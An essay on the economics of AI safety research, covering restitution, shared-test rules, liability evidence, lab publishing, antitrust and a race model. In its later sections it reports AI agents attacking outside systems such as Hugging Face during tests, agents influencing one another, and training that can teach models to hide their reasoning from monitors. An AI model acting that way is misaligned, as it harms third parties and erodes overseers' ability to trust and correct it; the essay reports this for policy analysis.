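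He would allow a charge only if the market, the government and voluntary agreement had all failed to provide the benefit, and only if enforcement was not too expensive. The recipient would pay either the value of the benefit it indisputably received or its share of the reasonable cost, whichever was lower. Because of the cost cap, a company that lawfully created a danger and then removed it for $1 million could not charge people $10 million for their relief, so it would gain nothing by creating the danger.

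The cap also makes courts less likely to overestimate the benefit. A neighbour may have been about to put up something better, in which case the landowner's building is worth less to him than it appears. Recipients may also lack the cash to pay for a gain they cannot easily sell. Porat acknowledges the objection that his rule makes people pay for things they never asked for, but answers that the conditions and the cap reduce its force. He argues that the law has been more willing to deal with harms because, if a company needed every potential victim's permission, any one of them could veto a useful activity. The law therefore lets the company go ahead and pay for the damage. Nobody can veto a benefit in that way. Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, later extended the comparison into eight liability rules for harms and benefits.

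Porat's rule works well in the five-developer example if each developer can pay its damages in full. The inventor would spend $100 million on the research and could charge each of its four rivals a fifth of that, or $20 million. It would collect $80 million and save $40 million in damages, leaving it $20 million better off. It would not need the rivals' agreement or a patent.

The rule would also work under shared liability when each developer has only $10 billion, where licence fees did not cover the cost. Porat's charge depends on the $40 million each developer gains when all five use the method, rather than on what a rival saves by adopting it, so the inventor could again collect $20 million from each rival.

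Under individual liability, though, developers with $10 billion would gain only $10 million each. Even if the inventor could charge its rivals their entire gain, it would collect $40 million and lose $50 million on the project. Most of the benefit would go to people who were spared an accident, and the inventor could not charge them.

### Sharing the cost of pesticide and chemical tests

Lawmakers have already created a charge of this type for some safety research. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must give the Environmental Protection Agency data on the pesticide's safety. A company that later wants to sell a similar product can rely on the first company's studies if it offers to pay for them.

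When the studies support a new active ingredient, the first company normally has ten years in which nobody else can use them without its permission. For 15 years after the first company submits the data, a newcomer that relies on it must offer payment. If the companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can take the dispute to binding arbitration. A newcomer that refuses to take part can lose its registration, and a first company that refuses can lose its right to payment.

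The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to register most substances they make or import in quantities of a ton or more a year. Companies registering the same substance must share the results of tests on vertebrate animals instead of repeating them. They must divide the cost in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, or equally if they cannot agree. Each company pays only for the information it needs for its own registration.

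These rules make the beneficiaries easy to find. A company has to apply before it can sell the product, and its application shows which studies it relies on. The newcomer benefits by not having to pay for the tests itself, so nobody has to estimate how many poisonings the studies prevented. The charge is also unlikely to make the newcomer sell a less carefully tested product, since it needs the data either way.

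### Could AI developers pay for one another's research?

AI developers mostly do not need a licence that depends on safety data, so nobody keeps a list of who relies on whose research. An inventor that wanted to charge for a published training method would have to inspect its rivals' training records, or trust them to admit using it. A charge that applied only to developers who used the method could also discourage some of them from using it.

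Several companies can use the same chemical test results because they sell the same substance, but one AI developer's test results reveal much less about another developer's model. A model's refusal to help with a biological weapon does not show that a rival's model will refuse too. A second developer therefore could not simply cite the first one's results, as a pesticide company can cite a competitor's.

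Developers could use the same safety test and split the cost of designing it. Suppose the law required developers to check for a particular danger before release, and a good test cost $20 million to design. If five developers used it, each would pay $4 million. A sixth developer that entered the market later would pay about $3.3 million, and the first five would each get back about $670,000. Each developer would still pay to run the test on its own model. The arrangement could also keep the test questions private, and so out of training data.

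Companies that adapt an open-weight model more closely resemble the later pesticide seller. If ten companies built products on the same model, each could rely partly on the original developer's tests and help pay for them. Each would still have to check the effects of its own changes, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

Charging for a hazard finding would be harder. The company that receives a warning may not have wanted it, and the warning's value depends on how likely the accident was. In another of Porat's examples, a resident hires a security firm to patrol her neighbourhood, and her neighbours' insurance premiums fall, which gives a court some evidence of what they gained. AI insurance could eventually provide similar evidence, but insurers do not yet sell enough catastrophe cover for their premiums to be a useful guide. For hazard findings, a levy or a duty to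 disclose seems more practical than a court case over how much the warning was worth to a rival.

### Future people and foreign users

Many of the people who will benefit from safety research have not been born. They cannot agree to a price or appear in court, and researchers need to be paid before these people can contribute anything. A government can charge them by borrowing money for research and leaving later taxpayers to repay it. This spreads the cost across a generation without identifying anyone in it, though those taxpayers have no say in what research the government funds.

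Foreign users exist now, but a national court or tax authority cannot usually make them pay for research that helped them avoid accidents. A country can charge foreign developers that sell within its borders, since they have customers and revenue there, but it has much less power over a company with no local business. Weil notes that damages can likewise be hard to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where it did the harm. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's liability judgments, but these would not by themselves create a duty to pay for research.

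In the five-developer example, suppose that 40% of the people the method protects live in the country considering a grant, and that developers bear none of the harm. The country's residents would gain $80 million from a project that costs $100 million. A government that counted only their benefit would refuse to pay, even though the project is worth $200 million to the world. It would pay the rest if other countries contributed more than $20 million, but each of them would prefer to get the method without contributing.

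## What other industries show about liability and safety research

Weil expects liability to make developers do more safety research, while Ramakrishnan expects it to make them avoid studying some dangers. Lawsuits against AI developers are too recent to show who is right. Manufacturers and doctors have faced lawsuits for much longer, and economists have studied how liability affected invention in manufacturing and medicine. Most measured research spending, patents or new products, which can rise or fall without any change in the amount of safety research.

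### Research budgets in manufacturing

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large manufacturers in a range of industries between 1984 and 1987. They measured exposure to lawsuits by the cost of liability insurance and compared it with research intensity, which is research spending relative to company size. At the sample's average level of liability, liability raised research intensity by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research would have spent 4.6%. The effect was positive at low and moderate levels of liability but negative at very high ones, and ten industry groups were at or near the turning point.

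Liability affected research on products more than research on manufacturing processes. This is some evidence that safety was the reason, because courts had become more willing to hold companies liable for unsafe designs, and a company can reduce that risk by redesigning its product. But Viscusi and Moore counted all product research, so the extra money could also have paid for improvements unrelated to safety.

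It is also unclear whether higher liability costs lead to more research or result from it. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with rapid technological change or many patents had higher liability costs relative to sales. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike novel technologies. The reason may instead be that new products injure more people. If so, research raises liability costs, and that accounts for some of the 15%. Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate.

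In his overall assessment in 2012, he argued that courts make excessive and unpredictable awards, so companies cannot tell which safety investments are worthwhile, and that liability often blocks innovations that would reduce accidents. This view is harsher than his own estimates support, since the average company in the 1993 sample was on the favourable side of the turning point.

Executives have also reported mixed effects from liability. In 1987 the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder International surveyed 101 senior executives at the largest listed American companies. Liability concerns had led over half of the companies to add safety features and about a fifth to decide against launching new products. The survey at least asked about safety directly, though executives might exaggerate both their companies' diligence and the damage that lawsuits do.

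### Damage caps and medical devices

A better test is to compare the same place before and after its law changes. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) does this using state caps on damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial harm. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 American states introduced or removed such caps, some more than once. The paper counts applications for medical device patents by inventors in each state, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

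Inventors applied for about 14% fewer device patents when their state had a cap. The median state without a cap produced 28 a year, so a decline of that size would mean about four fewer. The decline came mostly after five years. Caps had no noticeable effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so the decline probably wasn't due to a general drop in invention in those states.

The caps mainly affected doctors, who use the devices, because federal law restricts state claims against the manufacturers of devices that the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed. In Galasso and Luo's model, a doctor values a technology at b − rH, where b is the benefit to the patient, r is the chance of a bad outcome, and H is the loss the doctor expects from malpractice claims for each bad outcome, including lost time, stress and damage to her reputation, which insurance doesn't cover. A cap lowers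 H, and the table uses invented figures to show how this could change her choice.

| Technology | Benefit to patient | Chance of bad outcome | Value to doctor without cap (H = $20,000) | Value to doctor with cap (H = $8,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current treatment | $5,000 | 10% | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| Safer device | $4,500 | 5% | $3,500 | $4,100 |
| Stronger but riskier device | $6,000 | 20% | $2,000 | $4,400 |

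The cap leads the doctor to buy the riskier device instead of the safer one. Liability therefore encourages the inventor of the safer device and discourages the inventor of the riskier one, and we cannot tell from the model alone which effect is larger. The fall in patents suggests that doctors' demand for safer devices mattered more on average. As the model predicts, the fall was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics.

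This is indirect evidence that liability encourages safety research. But in the table, the safer device does less for the patient than the treatment it replaces, and the doctor buys it to avoid being sued. Something similar seems to happen in medical care generally. Kessler and McClellan (1996) found that limits on malpractice liability cut spending on older heart patients by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Some of the lost device patents may likewise have been for devices that protected doctors more than patients. The most valuable fifth of inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, showed no significant decline.

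Viscusi also cites a study by Rubin and Shepherd that linked damage caps and other limits on liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle accidents, between 1981 and 2000. This figure deserves some caution because so many things affect accidental deaths. But it is compatible with Galasso and Luo's result, because a state could lose device patents while its residents gained from treatments that doctors had been afraid to use.

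### When liability drives companies away

Liability risk for suppliers can reduce innovation by the companies they supply. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden rise in the legal risk facing American suppliers of polymers, the plastics used in medical implants. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected field with the change in unaffected fields over the same period. Innovation in implants fell substantially, but the number of polymer patents did not change significantly.

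A plausible reason is that a plastics company can avoid the risk by refusing to sell to implant manufacturers. If it has plenty of other customers, it still has reason to develop new polymers, but the implant manufacturers lose a material they need. The study covers implant innovation in general, so the lost work could have included both safer implants and more dangerous ones.

The most encouraging evidence for liability comes from lawsuits against large medical device companies. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that litigation appears to lead companies to develop safer devices. Companies introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits, but Galasso and Luo found no decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. The decline in the affected categories was temporary, according to a Cato Institute brief on the same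 research, also titled *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024).

A lawsuit against one company also led others that sold the same type of device to introduce fewer products, even though nobody had sued them. They may have learned about a hazard from the lawsuit, or just feared being sued next. But a company can make its products safer by dropping a dangerous design without discovering anything, so safer devices are not proof of new safety knowledge.

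Econlib, an online economics library, reports that ten of the thirteen companies making vaccines for five serious childhood diseases left the market because of rising liability costs. A company that no longer sells a vaccine has little reason to study its side effects. By contrast, Finkelstein (2004) found that policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. An increase in trials isn't directly comparable with a change in research budgets or patents, but it suggests that a reliable market can strongly encourage research.

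Public fear can also increase demand for safer products. In late 2009, the media extensively covered accidents in which CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. Galasso and Luo, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used patents and product clearances to show that the increase in perceived risk spurred the development of risk-reducing technologies. The study measured safety technology specifically, but it examined public fear rather than liability. Bad publicity would protect victims of cyberattacks less reliably, because they can't choose which AI model the attacker uses, whereas hospitals could choose different scanners.

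### What companies put in writing

Patents are a poor guide to what companies learn about hazards, since a company cannot patent the fact that its product is dangerous. It might also want to keep that fact quiet to protect its share price. Viscusi and Joni Hersch examined 29 product liability lawsuits and found that a company's shares fell relative to those of similar firms after an award against it, and even after newspapers reported that a suit was pending.

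Car recalls raise the same problem. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that recalls substantially reduced manufacturers' share value, although Hoffer and colleagues (1988) criticized their work. If investors punish recalls, a manufacturer has a strong reason to prevent defects, but also a reason not to announce defects in cars it has already sold. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether the manufacturer expects a regulator or a plaintiff to find the defect anyway.

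Studies of road deaths have not settled whether lawsuits made cars safer. Graham (1991) compared deaths among car occupants with the number of published court decisions on crash protection, and found no benefit from liability. But most suits settle before a court publishes a decision, and federal rules had already pushed manufacturers towards a common standard. The long-term trend does not answer the question either. Viscusi reports that deaths per 10,000 vehicles fell from 33.38 in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008, with no apparent connection to surges in liability costs.

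The evidence that liability discourages written records is stronger in cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators about what happens after a data breach. A company often has its lawyers hire the investigators, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. To protect that privilege, lawyers often restrict who can see the findings, and may tell investigators not to recommend improvements or write a final report.

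The company may then learn less from its own breach, and its insurer gets less information about which defences work. Interviews cannot establish how many later breaches resulted from this, but they show that the problem Ramakrishnan predicts for AI already affects technology companies with strong practical reasons to understand what went wrong.

A company that has suffered a data breach gets less dependable legal protection for its reports than a hospital that shares an error analysis with a patient safety organization. The company might lose legal privilege over a report by circulating it too widely, so its lawyers prefer fewer reports.

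Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) have since applied the lessons of cybersecurity to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. The comparison is close because an intrusion by an AI model is also a cybersecurity incident, and the developer may well call the same lawyers. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach is a counterexample because it includes details a plaintiff could use. But OpenAI had already admitted responsibility for a widely reported attack, so the report is weak evidence of what developers write down about incidents that no outsider has noticed.

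### How a safer method spreads

Medical malpractice also provides some evidence on how existing knowledge spreads. Some states switched from judging doctors by local customs to judging them by national standards. Frakes (2013) found that the use of various treatments and diagnostic procedures changed substantially after the switch. In their patent study, Galasso and Luo estimated that the switch had a small effect. A standard based on what others do may therefore change practice without producing many inventions. Ramakrishnan's proposed penalty for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer uses would probably have a similar result.

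An inventor's willingness to share a patented method depends partly on how much rivals will pay for it, and that amount differs between strict liability and negligence. In the five-developer example, suppose each system starts with a 0.5% chance of an accident and every developer can pay damages in full. The method then reduces each system's expected harm from $200 million to $160 million.

| Rule | Rival's expected damages without the method | Rival's expected damages with the method | Most the rival would pay for a licence |
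|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200m | $160m | $40m |
| Negligence, court does not expect developers to use the method | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, court expects it and awards damages only for accidents it would have prevented | $40m | $0 | $40m |
| Negligence, court expects it and awards damages for every accident | $200m | $0 | $200m |

Under strict liability, a rival would pay at most the value of the harm the method prevents on its system. Under negligence, that maximum depends on what courts require and can be far too low or far too high. When it is too high, the inventor could charge its four rivals up to $800 million for a method that cost $100 million to develop and prevents $160 million of harm on their systems. But a court might not consider it careless to refuse such an expensive licence, which would bring the price down.

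Under negligence, publishing a safety method can raise the standard of care. An inventor with an enforceable patent therefore has a reason to publicize how well its method works, because rivals will need a licence once courts expect them to use it.

### Does this evidence apply to frontier AI?

The percentages do not transfer to frontier AI, which depends on a handful of very large companies. The 14% fall in device patents remained when Galasso and Luo excluded the ten companies with the most patents, and a good part of it came from practising doctors who invent devices. In frontier AI, one chief executive's opinion of the danger could matter more than any average effect of liability. With so few companies, a change of that size would also be practically impossible to detect.

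Research prompted by liability may also come too late. If AI developers took five years to respond, as device inventors mostly did, they would have replaced their models several times before the research appeared. They can change a product much faster, for example by making it refuse certain requests. Liability may therefore affect what AI systems are allowed to do long before it affects what anyone knows about making them safe.

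Viscusi and Moore's general finding that moderate liability encourages research and very high liability discourages it is more likely to apply. But the effect would differ greatly between developers. If the 0.5% chance of an accident in the example is an annual risk, a developer that can pay in full has an expected liability of $200 million a year. That is 1% of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual sales and 20% for one with $1 billion.

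However, the smaller company may not bear that burden. If it has only $1 billion to lose, its expected payment is $5 million a year, or 0.5% of sales, so it has little reason to do research or leave the market. If it were required to insure against the full $40 billion, a fair premium would be at least $200 million. A rule meant to make a small developer take catastrophes seriously could therefore put it out of business, which might be the right result if its systems were that dangerous.

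Insurers would also have to set that premium without a long record of claims. In the 1980s, when claims against manufacturers became costly and hard to predict, insurers raised their prices and sometimes refused to insure them. Viscusi argues that punitive damages are especially unpredictable. By 2008, American courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million. The near-miss awards that made Weil's proposal work in the five-developer example were $3 billion each, so it is hard to predict from past awards how companies would respond.

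Medical device companies also differ from AI developers in what they must test. Regulators can require evidence about a device before it goes on sale, so its manufacturer cannot protect itself from lawsuits simply by remaining ignorant. The device studies show what liability does when regulation already makes companies produce some safety information, so they do little to answer Wagner's and Ramakrishnan's concern about companies that can choose not to investigate.

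Lawsuits over one type of device did not reduce new products in other categories, but a frontier model's uses do not divide into such clear categories. Ramakrishnan calls these models "polymathic" because the same model can serve many commercial, social and military purposes. A developer that loses a suit over medical advice can restrict medical answers, but it cannot withdraw the model without losing the customers who use it to write software.

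The implant study is more relevant, because frontier developers also supply a component that other companies build on. A developer that earned very little from medical start-ups but could owe billions for their mistakes might refuse to serve them. It might also refuse outside safety researchers, who bring in almost no revenue and sometimes need access to a model with its safeguards removed. Liability could reduce independent research even if the developer's own research continued, so a liability law might need to protect suppliers that give researchers access.

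The cybersecurity findings are the most likely to hold for AI. Lawyers' advice to avoid written reports depends on what plaintiffs can obtain in court, so it would be much the same whether an industry had five companies or 5,000. A developer with a new and poorly understood technology may need those reports more than most companies do, because its engineers cannot draw on decades of earlier accidents to work out what probably went wrong.

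## What frontier developers now research and share

Frontier developers publish a fair amount of their safety research, although nobody requires them to publish most of it. If they voluntarily shared everything useful, there would be much less need for laws or payments to encourage sharing. It is hard to tell whether they do, because researchers can count published papers but not the findings that stay inside a company.

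### Counting the papers

The 2024 survey by Delaney and colleagues is now mainly a historical baseline. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as a preprint server, for papers the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept only technical work on making large-scale accidents and misuse of AI systems less likely. This left 80 papers, which they sorted by the topic each fitted best. They also considered what companies would gain from each topic through better products, a better reputation or easier compliance with regulation.

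| Topic | Papers | How the research could improve products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May reveal ways to make models more capable |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, and may limit what models can do |
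| Honesty | 3 | Makes models more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little for current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave | 1 | Little |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Helps AI agents work together |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 0 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

The topic with the clearest commercial value had the most papers, which is consistent with the spillover argument, but other topics fit it less well. Honesty research would also help sell products but had only three papers, while interpretability had 19 even though its benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that its history and values might explain this better than its commercial incentives.

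They expected companies to remain reluctant to build models that misbehave on purpose, because the work could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and because a company that had demonstrated a danger might be more likely to lose a negligence case. This extends Ramakrishnan's concern about test records to a whole field of research. They acknowledged that Anthropic, which pioneered the approach, might continue anyway, and it has since published more of this work.

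The survey found no company research on interactions between AI systems, though its search terms missed a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents that DeepMind had published. The gap looks worse after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents influenced one another through messages during the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. One reason for companies to neglect the topic is that it is hard to tell whose system is to blame when several interact badly.

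Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a broader count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covering January 2020 to March 2025 and adding Meta and Microsoft. They used an OpenAI model to classify papers and included work on bias and on systems already in use. They found 383 safety and reliability papers from the five companies, about one in six of their papers on generative AI. The figure for six leading American universities was about one in eight.

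These figures don't suggest that companies ignore safety more than academics do. But the companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities like copyright infringement. The universities' share was only 6%, even though they had no products to protect. This may be partly because outsiders cannot see most of what happens when people use a company's model.

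Lennart Finke's *how much of ai labs research is safety* tracks safety work as a share of three AI labs' publications, with data running to 2025. He had an AI model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched, so the apparent decline may partly or even wholly result from where Anthropic publishes.

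Another reader's more basic objection was that companies publish very little of their research on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a company completes 100 capability projects and 20 safety projects, and publishes ten of each. Safety makes up half of its publications but only a sixth of its research. If it then stops publishing capability work, safety's share of its publications rises to 100% without anyone doing more safety research.

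### What companies share in other ways

Strauss and colleagues' counts exclude system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and limitations when they release it. These cards contain some of the most useful disclosures. They often include hazard findings, and a rival can learn from both the result and the method of testing.

OpenAI said in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that its training process had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models. Such grading can teach a model to hide what it is thinking, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. OpenAI fixed the process, reported finding no clear evidence of damage, and described the case in an update to its published safety material. Any rival that trains reasoning models could check for the same mistake.

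Google DeepMind has also published conclusions about what did not work. In December 2025 its interpretability team explained why it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and towards more practical goals. This could save another developer years of research on an approach that a well-funded team had found disappointing. A company has little commercial reason to give a rival that advice, so the decision to publish suggests that researchers' own values and reputations matter.

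Developers also release tools. In October 2025 Anthropic published the code for Petri, which uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour. A tool is often more useful than a paper because the recipient doesn't have to rebuild the method from a description.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. They published the results that August, each letting a direct competitor report unflattering findings about its products. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Refusing helped them avoid false statements, but their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer.

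This exercise is probably the best evidence that rivals will voluntarily share hazard findings, but it was a pilot between two companies and covered models already on sale. A rival's tests would be more valuable before release, when the developer could still fix or withhold the model, but that is also when the developer has the most commercial secrets to protect.

The Frontier Model Forum provides a more permanent channel for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, a member that discovers a way around its model's safeguards can warn the others without revealing the method to criminals.

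The agreement is well suited to sharing dangerous information, but it leaves out developers that don't belong to the Forum. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much members exchange. By signing, companies showed they were willing to set up a channel, but they may not use it for findings that would embarrass them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on information sharing. In July 2026 its expert reviewers gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−. So voluntary openness varies a lot, even among companies with comparable legal duties.

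The grades are a poor measure of whether one developer's findings reach another. The ten indicators include whether a company publishes its models' instructions, how it engages with proposed laws, and whether it endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The evidence runs only to 3 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

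The same index describes some limits on disclosure in companies' own policies. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a sufficiently capable model and its public version omits important information. The reviewer sees the omitted material, except where the law forbids it or Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Many employees also see the full report, but rivals do not. OpenAI's safety framework has no written requirement to tell any outside body that a model has exceeded the framework's threshold for unacceptable risk.

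Companies can also change these policies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have created a lasting replacement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do. Pausing costs far more than publishing a paper, so companies might keep sharing research. But a company that decides it can no longer keep one commitment may reconsider the others.

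### What came out after the July incidents

The incidents of summer 2026 tested developers' openness more than ordinary research does, because the findings were embarrassing and could have led to lawsuits. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports the same day.

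OpenAI admitted responsibility soon after its investigators made the connection. Its later report was detailed enough to help other developers, but it came out about six weeks after the attack. A developer running similar tests in July would have benefited from even a short, tentative warning that impossible tasks might lead agents to attack outside systems.

The disclosure was also not entirely voluntary in practice. Silence would have been risky because someone might eventually have identified OpenAI from Hugging Face's own records. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its products' safety by concealing known weaknesses, as CNA explained in September.

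On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Some of these incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned about the earliest one roughly three months after it happened and nine days after OpenAI's announcement. These dates don't show whether Anthropic had known and kept quiet or had only just found out. If it had just found out, OpenAI's disclosure may have helped by showing other companies what to look for.

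By mid-September, outside researchers had identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents, according to CNA. All these cases involved systems belonging to others, who might have noticed the damage and gone public. When a model deceives its developer inside the company, there may be no outside victim and no log that outsiders can read. The summer's disclosures are therefore weak evidence about how companies treat failures they could keep secret.

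### Commercial secrets and dangerous details

Companies have a reason to research safety methods that also improve their products, but they also have a reason to keep the results secret. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to do more work on honesty, but warned that they might not publish it. Finke reported that DeepMind safety researchers he knew seemed to find it harder than those elsewhere to get permission to publish. His account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the incentive to keep results secret.

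Shared liability might not overcome this incentive. In the five-developer example, it made sharing the method worth an extra $30 million to the inventor. The inventor would still do better to keep the method secret if secrecy attracted customers worth more than $30 million.

The danger of misuse is sometimes a better justification for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues thought it made companies especially likely to leave robustness research unpublished, so low publication counts in this field may reflect caution rather than neglect. The danger is a good reason not to publish a working attack, but it doesn't explain why a company would refuse to send the details to a trusted rival.

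Strauss and colleagues point out that only AI companies can see user conversations, internal incident reports and much of the data they use to shape a model's behaviour. Because sharing these could expose a company to lawsuits, Strauss and colleagues suggest giving outside researchers structured access and protecting companies from liability for providing it. Automated tools can already summarize conversations while protecting users' privacy. But when Anthropic introduced one called Clio, it left out business customers who connect to the model through their own software, so a danger that arises mainly in those customers' products could easily go unnoticed.

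### When cooperation may break antitrust law

Antitrust law gives companies a third reason for caution, because it restricts agreements between competitors. American courts treat price-fixing agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, but they judge most research partnerships under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this more lenient treatment to qualifying joint research projects and to organizations that develop standards. If the participants notify the government in time, a successful antitrust plaintiff can usually recover only its actual losses, instead of the standard three times that amount. The Act doesn't protect agreements to exchange sales or pricing information that the research doesn't require.

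The joint $100 million project in the five-developer example should fit easily within these rules. The developers would agree to pay for a method that none would fund alone, and they could still compete on price and quality. A warning about a dangerous flaw would also be fairly easy to defend if it left out unnecessary details about future products.

An agreement to delay every company's next model until someone fixed the flaw would be much riskier. The companies would be limiting competition with each other, and customers might lose a better product. Even if the companies had an excellent safety reason, a court could ask whether a narrower agreement would have worked. Antitrust is therefore a stronger objection to coordinated pauses than to sharing research, though cautious lawyers may discourage both.

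Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and to meet regularly to set safety standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and a voluntary accord cannot change antitrust law. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

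Congress could reduce the uncertainty with a narrow antitrust exemption, as Friedman suggested for developers that share liability. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a temporary law, set a precedent by letting companies exchange technical information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. A similar rule for AI could cover hazard findings, incident records and safety tests. A broader exemption might let the largest developers agree on standards that smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet.

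### A race in which everyone publishes

Developers could share capability findings, meaning discoveries that make models more powerful, as well as safety knowledge. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks what would happen if they did. The "prize" in the title is commercial leadership, not a research award.

In Gan's model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Spending more gets them to a system that surpasses human scientists sooner, but leaves less time to learn how to make such a system safe. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys the future value of all of them. Each developer tries to maximize

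U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

Here H is the accumulated risk of catastrophe across the industry, T is the number of months the developer takes to finish, and r is the rate at which it discounts later profits. B is what the developer is worth if it survives without winning, Π is the size of the prize, and p is the developer's chance of winning it. Finishing earlier raises p, so each developer has a reason to hurry even though all three face the risk of catastrophe.

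Gan then works out how much an extra month of delay must reduce H before a developer will accept it. With N equal developers racing, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With three developers, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated risk by about 8.3 percentage points. A rule that bound all three to the same pace would need a reduction of only 0.25 points to justify the delay, because no developer could lose its place to another.

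Publishing every capability finding immediately has the same effect as that rule in the model. No developer can get ahead, so moving faster no longer helps it win the prize. Each developer's research also advances all three systems at once, so the developer takes account of the whole risk it creates instead of a third of it.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
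|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate research, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Binding common pace, or immediate publication of all capability findings | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model leaves out the money developers earn from customers along the way, which is partly why the best level of capability research in the model can be almost zero. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, a common pace reduces it to about 4%.

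The more serious difficulty is that Gan assumes everyone publishes. A developer that secretly kept one important finding would regain a head start, so the race gives it a reason not to cooperate. Gan acknowledges that published findings would also reach foreign competitors. The model includes only the danger that developers lose control of their systems and leaves out the harm criminals could do with the published findings.

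Gan notes that publishing safety findings would have a different effect, but doesn't calculate it. His results on more productive safety research offer a rough guide, since a developer that receives its rivals' findings learns faster. If every developer learned 25% faster and kept its pace unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because developers would respond to the lower danger by speeding up, it would fall only to 66%. If they learned twice as fast, it would fall to 44%, or to 32% without the speed-up.

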